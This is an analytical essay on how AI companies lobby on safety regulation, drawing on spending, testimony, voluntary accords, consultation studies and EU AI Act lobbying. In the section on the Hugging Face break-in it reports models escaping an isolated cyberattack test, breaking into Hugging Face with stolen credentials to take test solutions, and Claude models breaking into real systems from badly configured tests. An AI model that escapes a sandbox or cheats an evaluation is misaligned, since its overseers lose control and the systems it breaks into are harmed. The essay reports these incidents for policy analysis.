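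Counts of "AI lobbying" across the economy are an even worse measure of lobbying on safety regulation. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025, counting anyone who reported the subject at least once. Some of these lobbyists work for industries that oppose the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and Bloomberg Government counts it among the groups that stand to lose most from widespread use of AI.

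Sorting clients by industry doesn't isolate lobbying about AI. *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, notes that such lobbying could fall under software, electronics, telecommunications or venture capital in the categories used by OpenSecrets, a database of political money.

### Lobbying costs against revenue

These sums are small compared with the companies' revenue. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter. Its $5.9 million of lobbying was about $9 for every $100,000 of that revenue.

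Anthropic's $2.11 million would be the same share, about 0.009 percent, of roughly $23 billion in quarterly revenue. It would be about 0.02 percent of $10 billion and 0.2 percent of $1 billion. At any of these revenue levels, the company could multiply its lobbying budget several times with little effect on its finances.

The possible savings are also far larger than the cost. In the same quarter, Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for its agreement with 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media. Lobbying would repay the whole $5.9 million if it cut the chance of another charge that size by 0.06 percentage points. The same arithmetic explains Kang's finding that lobbying paid well for energy companies even though it rarely changed the outcome.

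Since lobbying is so cheap for these companies, a small budget doesn't mean they care little about a law. The number of useful people to hire and officials to meet may limit how much they spend on lobbying, or they may prefer to spend on elections.

### What spending can prove

A rising budget is good evidence that Washington is becoming a higher priority for a company. The money also pays for lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 of them working for the six companies in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 in the first, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet paid 111 of them and Meta 86. Thirty-one worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six, so a single meeting with a Senate aide might serve more than one client.

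It is harder to establish whether this spending influenced policy. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* observes that national policy changed in ways that suited the biggest spenders. Its examples include President Trump's December 2025 order to limit state AI laws, which Meta and OpenAI had opposed as a patchwork. This suggests influence, but companies also spend more when a government is receptive, and this administration already wanted light federal rules. Nvidia's lobbying budget rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, the year it won permission for its chip sales. The lobbying may have worked, or Nvidia may have seen a decision coming and hired people to follow it.

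Companies can also lose despite this spending. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies had clearly lost their fight to make Congress block state AI laws, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. She still thought the companies had had a good quarter, because little else had changed in regulation, and she credited their lobbying for the government's preference for mild signals over enforceable rules. She may be right, but the filings can't confirm it because they don't show what officials would have done without the lobbying.

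The filings also can't show how much money is on each side, because the law doesn't require anyone to divide their spending by issue and position. The companies may outspend their critics by a wide margin, but Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstates the gap when Infobae quotes him as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability. His own group files lobbying reports, and Anthropic, which publicly supports giving government power to block dangerous releases, spent almost as much as Nvidia in the third quarter.

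## What executives have told lawmakers in testimony and public statements

Lobbying reports leave out what a company asked for. Executives' testimony and essays fill part of that gap because they are public and dated, so anyone can check whether an executive still holds the same view two years later. These statements don't show what executives ask for in private. For example, OpenAI's published plan for a federal law doesn't prove what Sam Altman asked congressional leaders for when he met them in June 2026.

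### Altman and the power to stop a model

Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency that would license the most capable models and could take a licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Altman agreed when Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

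He told one senator that licensing was meant for much more powerful systems than the models of 2023. He told another that small companies, researchers and open-source developers should face lighter rules. He said a threshold of computing power would be the easiest way to draw the line, although he would have preferred to define the dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Several bills now use a computing threshold.

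IBM, the other company at the hearing, disagreed with Altman. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy officer, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. But the law firm Pillsbury named four senators from both parties, including Graham, who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

On 8 May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". He said prior government approval of models would be "disastrous" for that race, according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). He asked instead for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). The other three witnesses, Microsoft's president and the chief executives of the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave, gave a similar message, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

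Altman's change of position is hard to explain by saying that he only ever wanted licences for future systems. Models had become more capable by 2025, which should have strengthened the case for licensing, and "disastrous" is an objection to the method, not to its timing. The politics had also changed, with another party controlling the Senate and the committee wanting to hear about competition with China. Party alone can't be the explanation, since Graham, a Republican, had pushed for licences as hard as anyone. Altman may have been responding to the new politics or may have sincerely changed his mind, and his testimony isn't enough to tell which.

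OpenAI's June 2026 plan would make federal tests compulsory but would not let the government block a release. This is weaker than Altman's 2023 proposal, which would have barred the deployment of a model that failed its tests, but stronger than his position in 2025. In September the company urged Congress to adopt mandatory national rules before adjourning, which news coverage treated as a move toward regulation.

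### Amodei's requests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023. He asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips, to require new models to pass safety tests before release, as Altman had also proposed, and to fund research on how to test them.

His requests also became milder. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, he opposed the ban and proposed a national transparency standard. Companies would have to disclose how they test their models and manage the risks, which would let the public see that a company is taking a risk but wouldn't let anyone stop it. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes him calling federal preemption "too blunt". In January 2026 he published a 19,000-word essay on AI's dangers, and Semafor's summary lists transparency rules,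 chip export controls and safety research as his remedies.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework restored the power to block. Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

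Amodei also wanted laws, but he argued that they take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards voluntarily. On 30 November he returned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, its proposals include risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and government authority to block models that independent testers find unsafe. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

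| Date | Speaker | Should government be able to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| July 2023 | Amodei | Yes, in effect: models must pass tests before release |
| May 2025 | Altman | No: prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| June 2025 | Amodei | Not requested: a transparency standard, and no ban on state laws |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | No: compulsory tests without a power to block |
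| June 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, under listed conditions |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Yes, with checks that begin before training |

Both men asked for less regulation in 2025 than in 2023, and both companies asked for more in 2026. The political climate probably explains some of this, since rivals with different public reputations moved in the same direction. The differences are still large. Amodei never called government approval disastrous, and Anthropic later asked for a power that OpenAI's plan would not grant.

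Some critics think even Amodei's latest proposals are too weak. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes Amodei's insistence that his principles are a minimum and shouldn't become an excuse for broad preemption. But he doubts Anthropic's stated strategy of competing at the frontier so that rivals will copy its safety practices, because he says rivals copy the racing too.

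Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the call to slow down and called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Huang said that if experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and that companies may already face civil and criminal liability for what their AI does. Liability is a deterrent, but it applies mostly after the damage, and Amodei wants to prevent damage that no company could pay for. Nvidia also sells most of the chips used to train these models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. By contrast, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's proposal.

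Altman and Musk committed themselves to fairly little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit outside evaluators, a commitment that outsiders can at least check.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in change their positions?

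In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in an isolated environment with restricted internet access. Asianet Newsable's *Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window Into Automated Attacks* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them wider internet access, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. They then used several security flaws and stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems and take the solutions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, which OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* dates to 11–13 July.

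The break-in quickly became an argument for regulation, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's support for binding rules, because the company's June plan came about six weeks earlier. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that by July the company had also dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and had endorsed a much stronger one. Employees had complained about the first bill, so pressure from staff is one plausible cause. Before the break-in, Anthropic had also asked for a power to block releases.

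Afterwards, the executives mainly changed what they said about speed. Amodei said he wrote his September essay because AI was starting to help build its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving in the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman said that slowing down had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". The attack very probably mattered to Amodei, since he cites it himself, but he might have reached the same view from the pace of progress alone.

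OpenAI's executives say the company has also changed its conduct. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that it had slowed several training or testing runs and gone through a painful overhaul of its processes, according to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026). In November he added that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for over three years before he resigned, argues that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear, Tom's Hardware reports. The overhaul after July fits that criticism, since it followed the failure it was meant to prevent.

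After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed its records and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet from badly configured tests and broken into real systems. Amodei's call to slow down therefore came from a company with the same kind of problem, though a less severe one.

The break-in also exposed a weakness in many of the proposals. It happened during a company's own test, so a rule that applies only at public release, as in OpenAI's June plan, would not have prevented it. Amodei's November proposals come closer to addressing this, because they would require a risk assessment before a company uses a model internally.

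Lawmakers can also make a company answer for a specific incident, as OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to do at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026. Answers about what a company did can later be compared with logs and technical reports, which makes them much easier to check than answers about which laws it would welcome. But a foreign legislature has limited means of compelling an American company to change how it tests models in the United States.

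### Two sets of voluntary promises

Executives have twice gone to the White House to make safety promises in place of a law. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration that they would test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, with outsiders doing some of the testing. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks with one another and with governments, report publicly on their models' limits, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises were to last until regulation covered mostly the same issues.

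Six companies signed President Trump's accord of 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. Brockman signed for OpenAI. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure their AI doesn't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The commitment on hacking seems to be a response to the summer's break-ins. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board.

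| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Main promises | Testing before release, protection of unreleased models, sharing of risk information, public reports | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee, no unintended hacking |
| Who checks | Mostly the companies, with some outside testers | Auditors, and an overseer whom Trump said he would name |
| Legal penalty for breaking them | None in the document | None in the document |

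Neither document gives regulators new power to punish anyone. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as legally unenforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so a broken public promise might conceivably lead to a case, but that would be a slow and uncertain way to enforce a promise about laboratory security.

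The outside auditor is the accord's main improvement on the 2023 commitments, if the companies give auditors real access. Checking compliance with the earlier commitments depended largely on what each company chose to reveal. A company could also do what it had promised and still cause harm. OpenAI had promised to test its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the models attacked Hugging Face during such testing.

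The voluntary accord was an awkward result for executives who had spent September asking for mandatory rules. After meeting them, Trump said the industry needed no government guardrails and could police itself because its leaders "love our country", according to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. The executives' signatures gave him a reason to say that no law was necessary, though signing a voluntary document doesn't contradict asking for a law, and refusing the president would have carried risks.

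### The dispute over Greg Brockman

Critics have long suspected AI companies of asking for regulation in public while resisting it in practice. Brockman's political spending is the most useful test of that charge because it is on record. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC also funded by Andreessen Horowitz. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and Reuters counted at least 48 congressional races it was trying to influence in October 2026. Several of its candidates oppose what they call "heavy-handed" regulation, and one supports federal preemption. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, which was formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks.

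Brockman has said that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework, which someone could support while opposing fifty different state laws. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any insight into its operations.

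Transformer's reporting suggests that the separation is less complete. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up Leading the Future. People in AI policy circles believe that he chose one of its two leaders, and neither organisation denied it when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, told Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say".

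Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders make every decision. OpenAI said that Lehane was consulted at the start but is not currently involved. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he said "OpenAI", which would reconcile his first remark with the denials. His second remark is harder to reconcile with them, since "a say" means influence, regardless of who gave the money. But that remark is one man's description in a text message, and he added that the funders deal with the super PAC's leaders and not with him.

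The groups' positions also shifted with OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed the stronger Illinois bill shortly after OpenAI did, though only once the bill had passed. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Andreessen Horowitz, the super PAC's other large donor, backed a group that had opposed both bills, so the super PAC wasn't simply following that firm. OpenAI may have influenced these decisions, or the groups may have decided that opposing popular laws was a mistake.

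Brockman's explanation for his political donations makes it harder to separate his money from OpenAI's. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, he told WIRED that he gave because of OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies". He can spend his own money on that mission without acting for the company, but lawmakers who see OpenAI's president funding their opponents have little reason to make that distinction.

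The order of events makes Brockman look less inconsistent than the headlines do. Fortune (2025) reported the super PAC's launch in August 2025, about three months after Altman told the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. At that point, Brockman's donations roughly matched OpenAI's public position. The two diverged in 2026, when OpenAI endorsed state laws and asked for mandatory testing while the super PAC kept supporting candidates who opposed strict rules.

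*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance. At the end of September, the New York Times reported that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million he had pledged. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace the pressure on him. Casar instead credited progressives' campaign against the super PAC. Brockman's own message supports the employees' version, since he wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", but he didn't say that he had come to disagree with its aims.

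The charge of hypocrisy therefore fits the overall pattern better than it fits Brockman personally. For much of 2026, Brockman, OpenAI's president, funded a campaign against the kind of politician most likely to pass the laws the company said it wanted. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI paid for the campaign or that Brockman intended to undermine the company's proposals, and he stopped donating.

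Anthropic's political spending matches its public statements. Reuters reports that it has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption, as Amodei does. But that shows only that the company wants the policy it describes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down, the leader may keep its lead. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry police itself, which applies better to the voluntary parts of Amodei's plan than to the government veto he also supports.

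A company that slows down alone gives stronger evidence of sincerity because it risks falling behind its competitors. Amodei says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Outsiders would need to see the original schedule to know how much of that delay was voluntary.

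## What interviews, consultation responses and released documents show

Executives testify in public, but companies also lobby in private meetings, through trade associations and in written comments that few people read. Researchers and journalists have studied this lobbying by interviewing people who work on AI policy, analysing the comments and obtaining company papers under freedom of information laws. They have good evidence of how companies try to influence policy and what they ask for, but much weaker evidence of how much difference the lobbying made.

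### What policy experts described

The main interview study of American AI lobbying is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with Europeans. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

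Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which someone named each channel as important.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials, hold dinners and briefings | 13 |
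| Academic influence | Fund researchers and give them computing power | 10 |
| Control of information | Withhold facts about models, or publicise only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Trade on their executives' prestige and technical reputation | 7 |
| Media influence | Shape news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to candidates, or speaking invitations to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slow down the work of standards bodies | 1 |
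| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting includes telling lawmakers that regulation would make the US lose the race with China, and publishing a voluntary safety framework that lawmakers then use as their starting point. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have far more data than anyone in Congress, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

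A company can gain academic influence without changing anyone's mind, by giving a professorship or a seat on an advisory board to a researcher who already agrees with it. This resembles Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying, in which lobbyists help lawmakers who are already allies. A company can also control information simply by withholding it. One interviewee cited OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

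The numbers reflect what these experts noticed, which may not be what works best. A think-tank researcher can see a company's conference or its published framework, but not its chief executive's messages to a senator, so agenda-setting may have come first partly because it is visible. Wei's list also prompted their answers. Leaving out company staff avoided self-serving accounts, but it excluded the people who know what the lobbyists were trying to do.

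The ranking is also out of date because the interviews took place before the industry's large donations to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups. Interviewees pointed to donations and gifts in only four interviews, and one other interviewee expected them to matter later.

### What would count as regulatory capture

Despite their worries, most of the interviewees didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Whether they had depends on the definition of capture. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms seek strict rules, such as licensing, to keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the policy must harm the public interest and must result from industry influence.

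Both conditions are hard to establish. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would disagree about which policies harm the public. They mostly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those three thought legal barriers hardly matter in an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also doubts the classic theory, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. It is more concerned that other groups with reason to fear AI, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, might try to use a central AI regulator for their own ends.

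Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats regulatory capture as a reason to avoid new AI laws. He argues that legislators know too little to write detailed rules for a fast-changing technology, so companies like Google and Facebook shape the rules meant to constrain them. He prefers that courts apply general law on fraud, contracts and injury. But if most of Wei's interviewees are right, companies can also benefit from preventing regulation, and Dickinson's remedy would give them that outcome without their having to lobby for it. Court cases, like the liability rules that Huang relies on, also come mostly after the damage has happened.

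More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled a longer list of channels in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identifying 27 mechanisms and finding 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification in those articles was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers say they didn't try to measure how far capture had gone.

Their counts depend heavily on which articles they read and on judgement. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they didn't agree on a single mechanism until they discussed it. The definition is also very broad, since it includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which doesn't necessarily influence the people who write the law.

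### Who answers consultations, and with what evidence

Written comments to government agencies are easier to study, because agencies usually publish them. One theory of regulatory capture predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this prediction by counting the sources that commenters cited.

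The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI that had each led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They dropped comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. In a sample they checked by hand, about four in five of the extracted citations were correct.

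Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses, so companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

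Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators with information. That conclusion is fair but limited, because a citation count is a poor measure of what a company tells a regulator. An AI developer that describes its own unpublished test results has nothing to cite, and those results may be what the regulator lacks. The business category also includes all kinds of companies, not just AI developers.

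The researchers also suggest that businesses cite their own research the most, but their figures don't support this. Universities' own work made up 40 percent of the research they cited, compared with 16 percent for businesses. But 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. That comparison relies on only 117 business citations.

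None of this shows whether the comments changed anything, and earlier research on the question is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love (2026), which found that, across 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect the rule in court, so a mention in the final document doesn't necessarily mean the company got what it wanted.

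Individuals take part in large numbers, and wrote at least 8,327 of the 10,452 comments that Tran and colleagues excluded as too short. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with how each government asked for views. In Australia, individuals sent 36 percent of the responses and firms 24 percent. But the study argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns.

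### What companies asked for in the AI Action Plan

The largest of these American consultations was for President Trump's AI Action Plan. The comment period ended on 15 March 2025, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. Just Security, a law and policy site, reviewed submissions from organisations and found that energy, export controls, copyright and the override of state AI laws came up repeatedly.

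OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each published a submission. The table compares their main requests on regulation with the plan the White House released in July 2025.

| Company | Main requests, March 2025 | Corresponding part of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws, with voluntary federal cooperation instead; the right to train on copyrighted work | Steers federal funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules; no recommendation on copyright |
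| Anthropic | Government testing of models for national security risks; tighter chip export controls | Federal testing for such risks; stronger enforcement of export controls |
| Google | Override of state AI laws; copyright exceptions; export controls that burden American firms less | Funding pressure on states; no recommendation on copyright; stronger enforcement of export controls |
| Meta | Support for openly released models; confirmation that training on public data is fair use | Encouragement of open models; no recommendation on copyright |

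Every company got only part of what it asked for. The plan put pressure on states but couldn't override their laws, which only Congress or the courts can do. The preference for voluntary cooperation in OpenAI's written requests matched what Altman told the Senate two months later.

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to identify the topics in the consultation letters and the finished plan. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and focused less on individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives.

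This is evidence of whose subjects the government took up, but not that the letters caused it to choose them. Trump had already ordered his officials in January 2025 to remove barriers to American AI leadership, and the consultation asked how to do that. An administration with those aims would probably have produced a similar plan without any letters from companies. Taking up a subject also doesn't mean agreeing with the companies about it. A plan that discusses security at length, for example, could side with them or with their critics.

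The plan mostly made recommendations, but IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that the three executive orders released with it bound federal agencies. Two of them, on data centre permits and AI exports, suited the industry well. The third, against "woke AI" in government, came from the president's own political agenda and wasn't among the four companies' main requests.

### Expert knowledge, or an argument for delay?

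Companies also influence policy through what they say about the science of safety. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety work can protect people and weaken regulation at the same time. They use the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing laws and changing future ones. Encryption, for example, may help a company avoid duties that apply to readable personal data, while safety tests, in their view, can influence future laws.

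Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding security once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but they also call the science of testing "nascent", or too young for detailed legislation. OpenAI used that word in a 2023 response to a government request for comment, and Anthropic used it in its 2024 response to SB 1047, a California safety bill. Together, these claims support voluntary rules now and more research before binding ones. Companies also help fund that research, and Yew and Judge think this makes the voluntary system more credible.

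Both claims can be true. A test may reliably detect whether a model can help with a known kind of cyberattack, while no test can yet rule out dangers that researchers haven't thought of. An immature science is also a real reason to avoid writing a particular test into law. Yew and Judge's point is about the effect. They don't claim that the safety techniques fail or that companies use them in bad faith. They illustrate the effect with quotations but don't show that a lawmaker changed a bill because of the argument.

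Company positions in 2026 only partly fit their account. Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block releases, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for voluntary rules. But OpenAI's plan delays compulsory testing until CAISI is ready, so the immaturity of the science could still postpone testing requirements for years, particularly if Congress doesn't fund CAISI.

The best argument for industry involvement is that lawmakers need knowledge that few people outside the companies have. Wei and colleagues accept this and describe some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. One of their interviewees said companies may pay for technical staff in government because badly designed rules are bad for business. The former congressional staffer noted that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. The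 experts may be preventing mistakes or bringing the industry's assumptions with them, and may often be doing both.

The same staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime. They gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited their employer. Lawmakers can't easily tell the two apart without another expert who is independent of the industry, so Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding. Lawmakers could then still learn from the companies but challenge their claims more easily.

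### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the best case for comparing company requests with a finished law, because many of the requests and the successive drafts are now public. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, banned a few uses of AI and placed heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. It contained little on general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to almost any use.

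In its response to the draft Act, Google asked the EU to make clear that the law did not cover open-source software. Yew and Judge write that the final Act granted this exemption, but it is narrower than Google wanted. It does not cover open-source systems that are high-risk, fall under one of the bans or have to meet the Act's transparency duties. Google also warned that privacy technology would make it hard to give authorities direct access to datasets. The final Act still entitles regulators to the training data of high-risk systems when they need it for their work.

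In 2022, EU governments were considering whether to treat general-purpose models as high-risk if customers could use them in high-risk ways. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work, and suggested relying on labels instead. TIME published the paper with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

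The final Act largely matches OpenAI's position on both points. It doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and it requires labels for some AI-generated content. But Microsoft and Google had also argued that the main burden should fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use, so officials might have reached the same result if OpenAI had sent nothing.

The paper became public about a month after Altman had asked the US Senate to require licences for AI systems. Those licences were meant for much more powerful systems, so the paper is weaker evidence than it seems that the company supported regulation in public while resisting it in private. But it did include specific objections that senators hadn't heard from him.

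The dispute resumed in late 2023, as negotiators were finishing the law. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company. A third interviewee described industry attempts to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

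This time the opponents of binding rules mostly lost. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose systemic risks, and their developers must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Mistral's side won a concession that exempts openly released models from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risks.

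Industry had far more contact with officials than its critics did. An interviewee told Wei that 77 percent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, a figure from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Yet the companies didn't get the voluntary system they wanted, so the number of meetings is a poor measure of lobbying success in Brussels too.

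The Act left many details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues criticise it because industry took part in the drafting, and they say successive drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights were optional. The final code does include a commitment for developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. Human rights groups therefore lost more in the drafting than people concerned with catastrophic risks did.

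OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, which suggests that at least one large company didn't get the text it wanted. Signing doesn't show that the other companies got the text they wanted, since the legal duties apply whether or not they sign.

Companies had more success seeking delays. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. That November, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital law. Birhane and colleagues accuse the Commission of uncritically adopting the industry's language. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

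The law moves the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The companies thus got delays of 16 and 12 months, rather than 24 for both. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, despite the request to postpone them. The law also added bans on AI-generated sexual images of children and on intimate imagery.

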